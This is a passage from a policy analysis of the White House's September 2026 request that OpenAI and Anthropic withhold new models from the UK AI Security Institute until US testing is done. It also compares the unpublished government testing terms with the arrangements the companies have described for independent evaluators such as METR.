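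An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Sean Cairncross, who heads that office, is one of the two men Lutnick had reportedly invited to help run CAISI. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company had written in its launch announcement that it was "coordinating with the U.S. government" to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible.

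### The American reason

A senior official told Politico that the United States wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. The official also gave another reason, "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The security argument has some force for a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. If fewer people have the model while American agencies are still repairing their systems, someone is less likely to use it against them. But the argument supports limiting the number of commercial users better than it supports excluding a government laboratory with a few dozen careful testers and a record of keeping developers' secrets. The UK AISI might also find flaws or weak safeguards that the Americans would want to know about. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher,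 called the Mythos decision a "worrying precedent" and noted that the British institute has more overall capacity than CAISI.

The argument from nationality predates this administration. An American official claiming the right to test first could cite the 2023 Bletchley statement, which gave a role to the country where a developer builds a model but didn't entitle that country to exclude others.

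The request also follows the sequence in the June order, which puts the US government ahead of other trusted partners. Britain comes after the United States if it counts as one of those partners; otherwise the order doesn't give it a place.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Ross Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reported that the White House request covered all three models. A rule that one country tests first can easily prevent the other from testing before release. If a company finishes a model three weeks before launch and American testers need all three weeks, British testers get it on launch day, along with everyone else. The two governments can avoid this by testing at the same time, as their institutes did with the upgraded Sonnet and o1 in 2024.

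The case of GPT-6 Astra shows that early British testing was still possible at the start of September. If the official's claim of a consistent policy is true, either American testers had finished with that model before OpenAI gave it to the British, or OpenAI did not follow the policy, and no public source establishes which.

### How little the voluntary terms protected

Britain had no obvious way to object under its written terms. Its published memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI include no promise of access to models, and no British official has publicly accused Anthropic of breaking an unpublished agreement. Google DeepMind did promise "priority technical access", but its American parent company could override that promise if it received a similar request and chose to comply.

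Nothing in the public record shows that the American agreements gave the United States a right to test models first. NIST had described access to models without saying it was exclusive. The White House did not need such a clause, because the companies are based in the United States, sell to its government, and in June had watched the Commerce Department cut Anthropic off from its foreign users. Britain had skilled testers but no comparable way to threaten the companies.

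Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute dependent on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make testing compulsory. A British law would help with models that developers want to sell in Britain, because the government could require a test before sale. It would do little about Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic initially offered only to American organizations. If the United States banned the export of a model that Britain required a company to submit for testing, the company would have to break one country's law or stay out of the British market.

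Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, called the Mythos decision "just the start of what is to come" and thought any British AI strategy that relied on Britain's safety institute for more than two more years was "unserious". This may be too pessimistic, since the White House, at least formally, asked only for a delay, and the British had tested another leading American model days earlier. Chatham House had warned in July that restricting foreign safety institutes would weaken the evidence that allies need in a shared crisis, which gives Washington a reason of its own to let them back in.

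These accounts date from September, so they do not show whether the White House request still applied in December 2026 or whether the UK AISI received the models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in the meantime. Neither government has published a rule that would answer the question for the next model.

### Terms that private evaluators could publish

The governments did not publish their terms, but the two companies described their arrangements with private evaluators. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff members had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the bank. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

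OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each group has an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and request a delay in publication, though the word "request" leaves some doubt about whether an assessor may refuse the delay.

These are companies' summaries, not contracts, and a company could interpret "confidential" broadly. Outsiders can still learn more about publication from them than from anything NIST has released about the memoranda. Someone who reads a METR report on Anthropic knows that the company could remove passages but could not suppress the whole report. When CAISI publishes nothing about an American model, the public can't tell whether the developer objected, officials ordered a pause or the staff never planned a report.

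The government could release the same few facts about its own agreements: whether the developer has a veto, what it may redact and how long it may delay a report. None of these facts would reveal how a model works. Unlike most private testing, some government testing is classified, so officials would need their own right to remove passages, and the government could disclose that right too. NIST already published terms of this kind in its 2023 consortium template.
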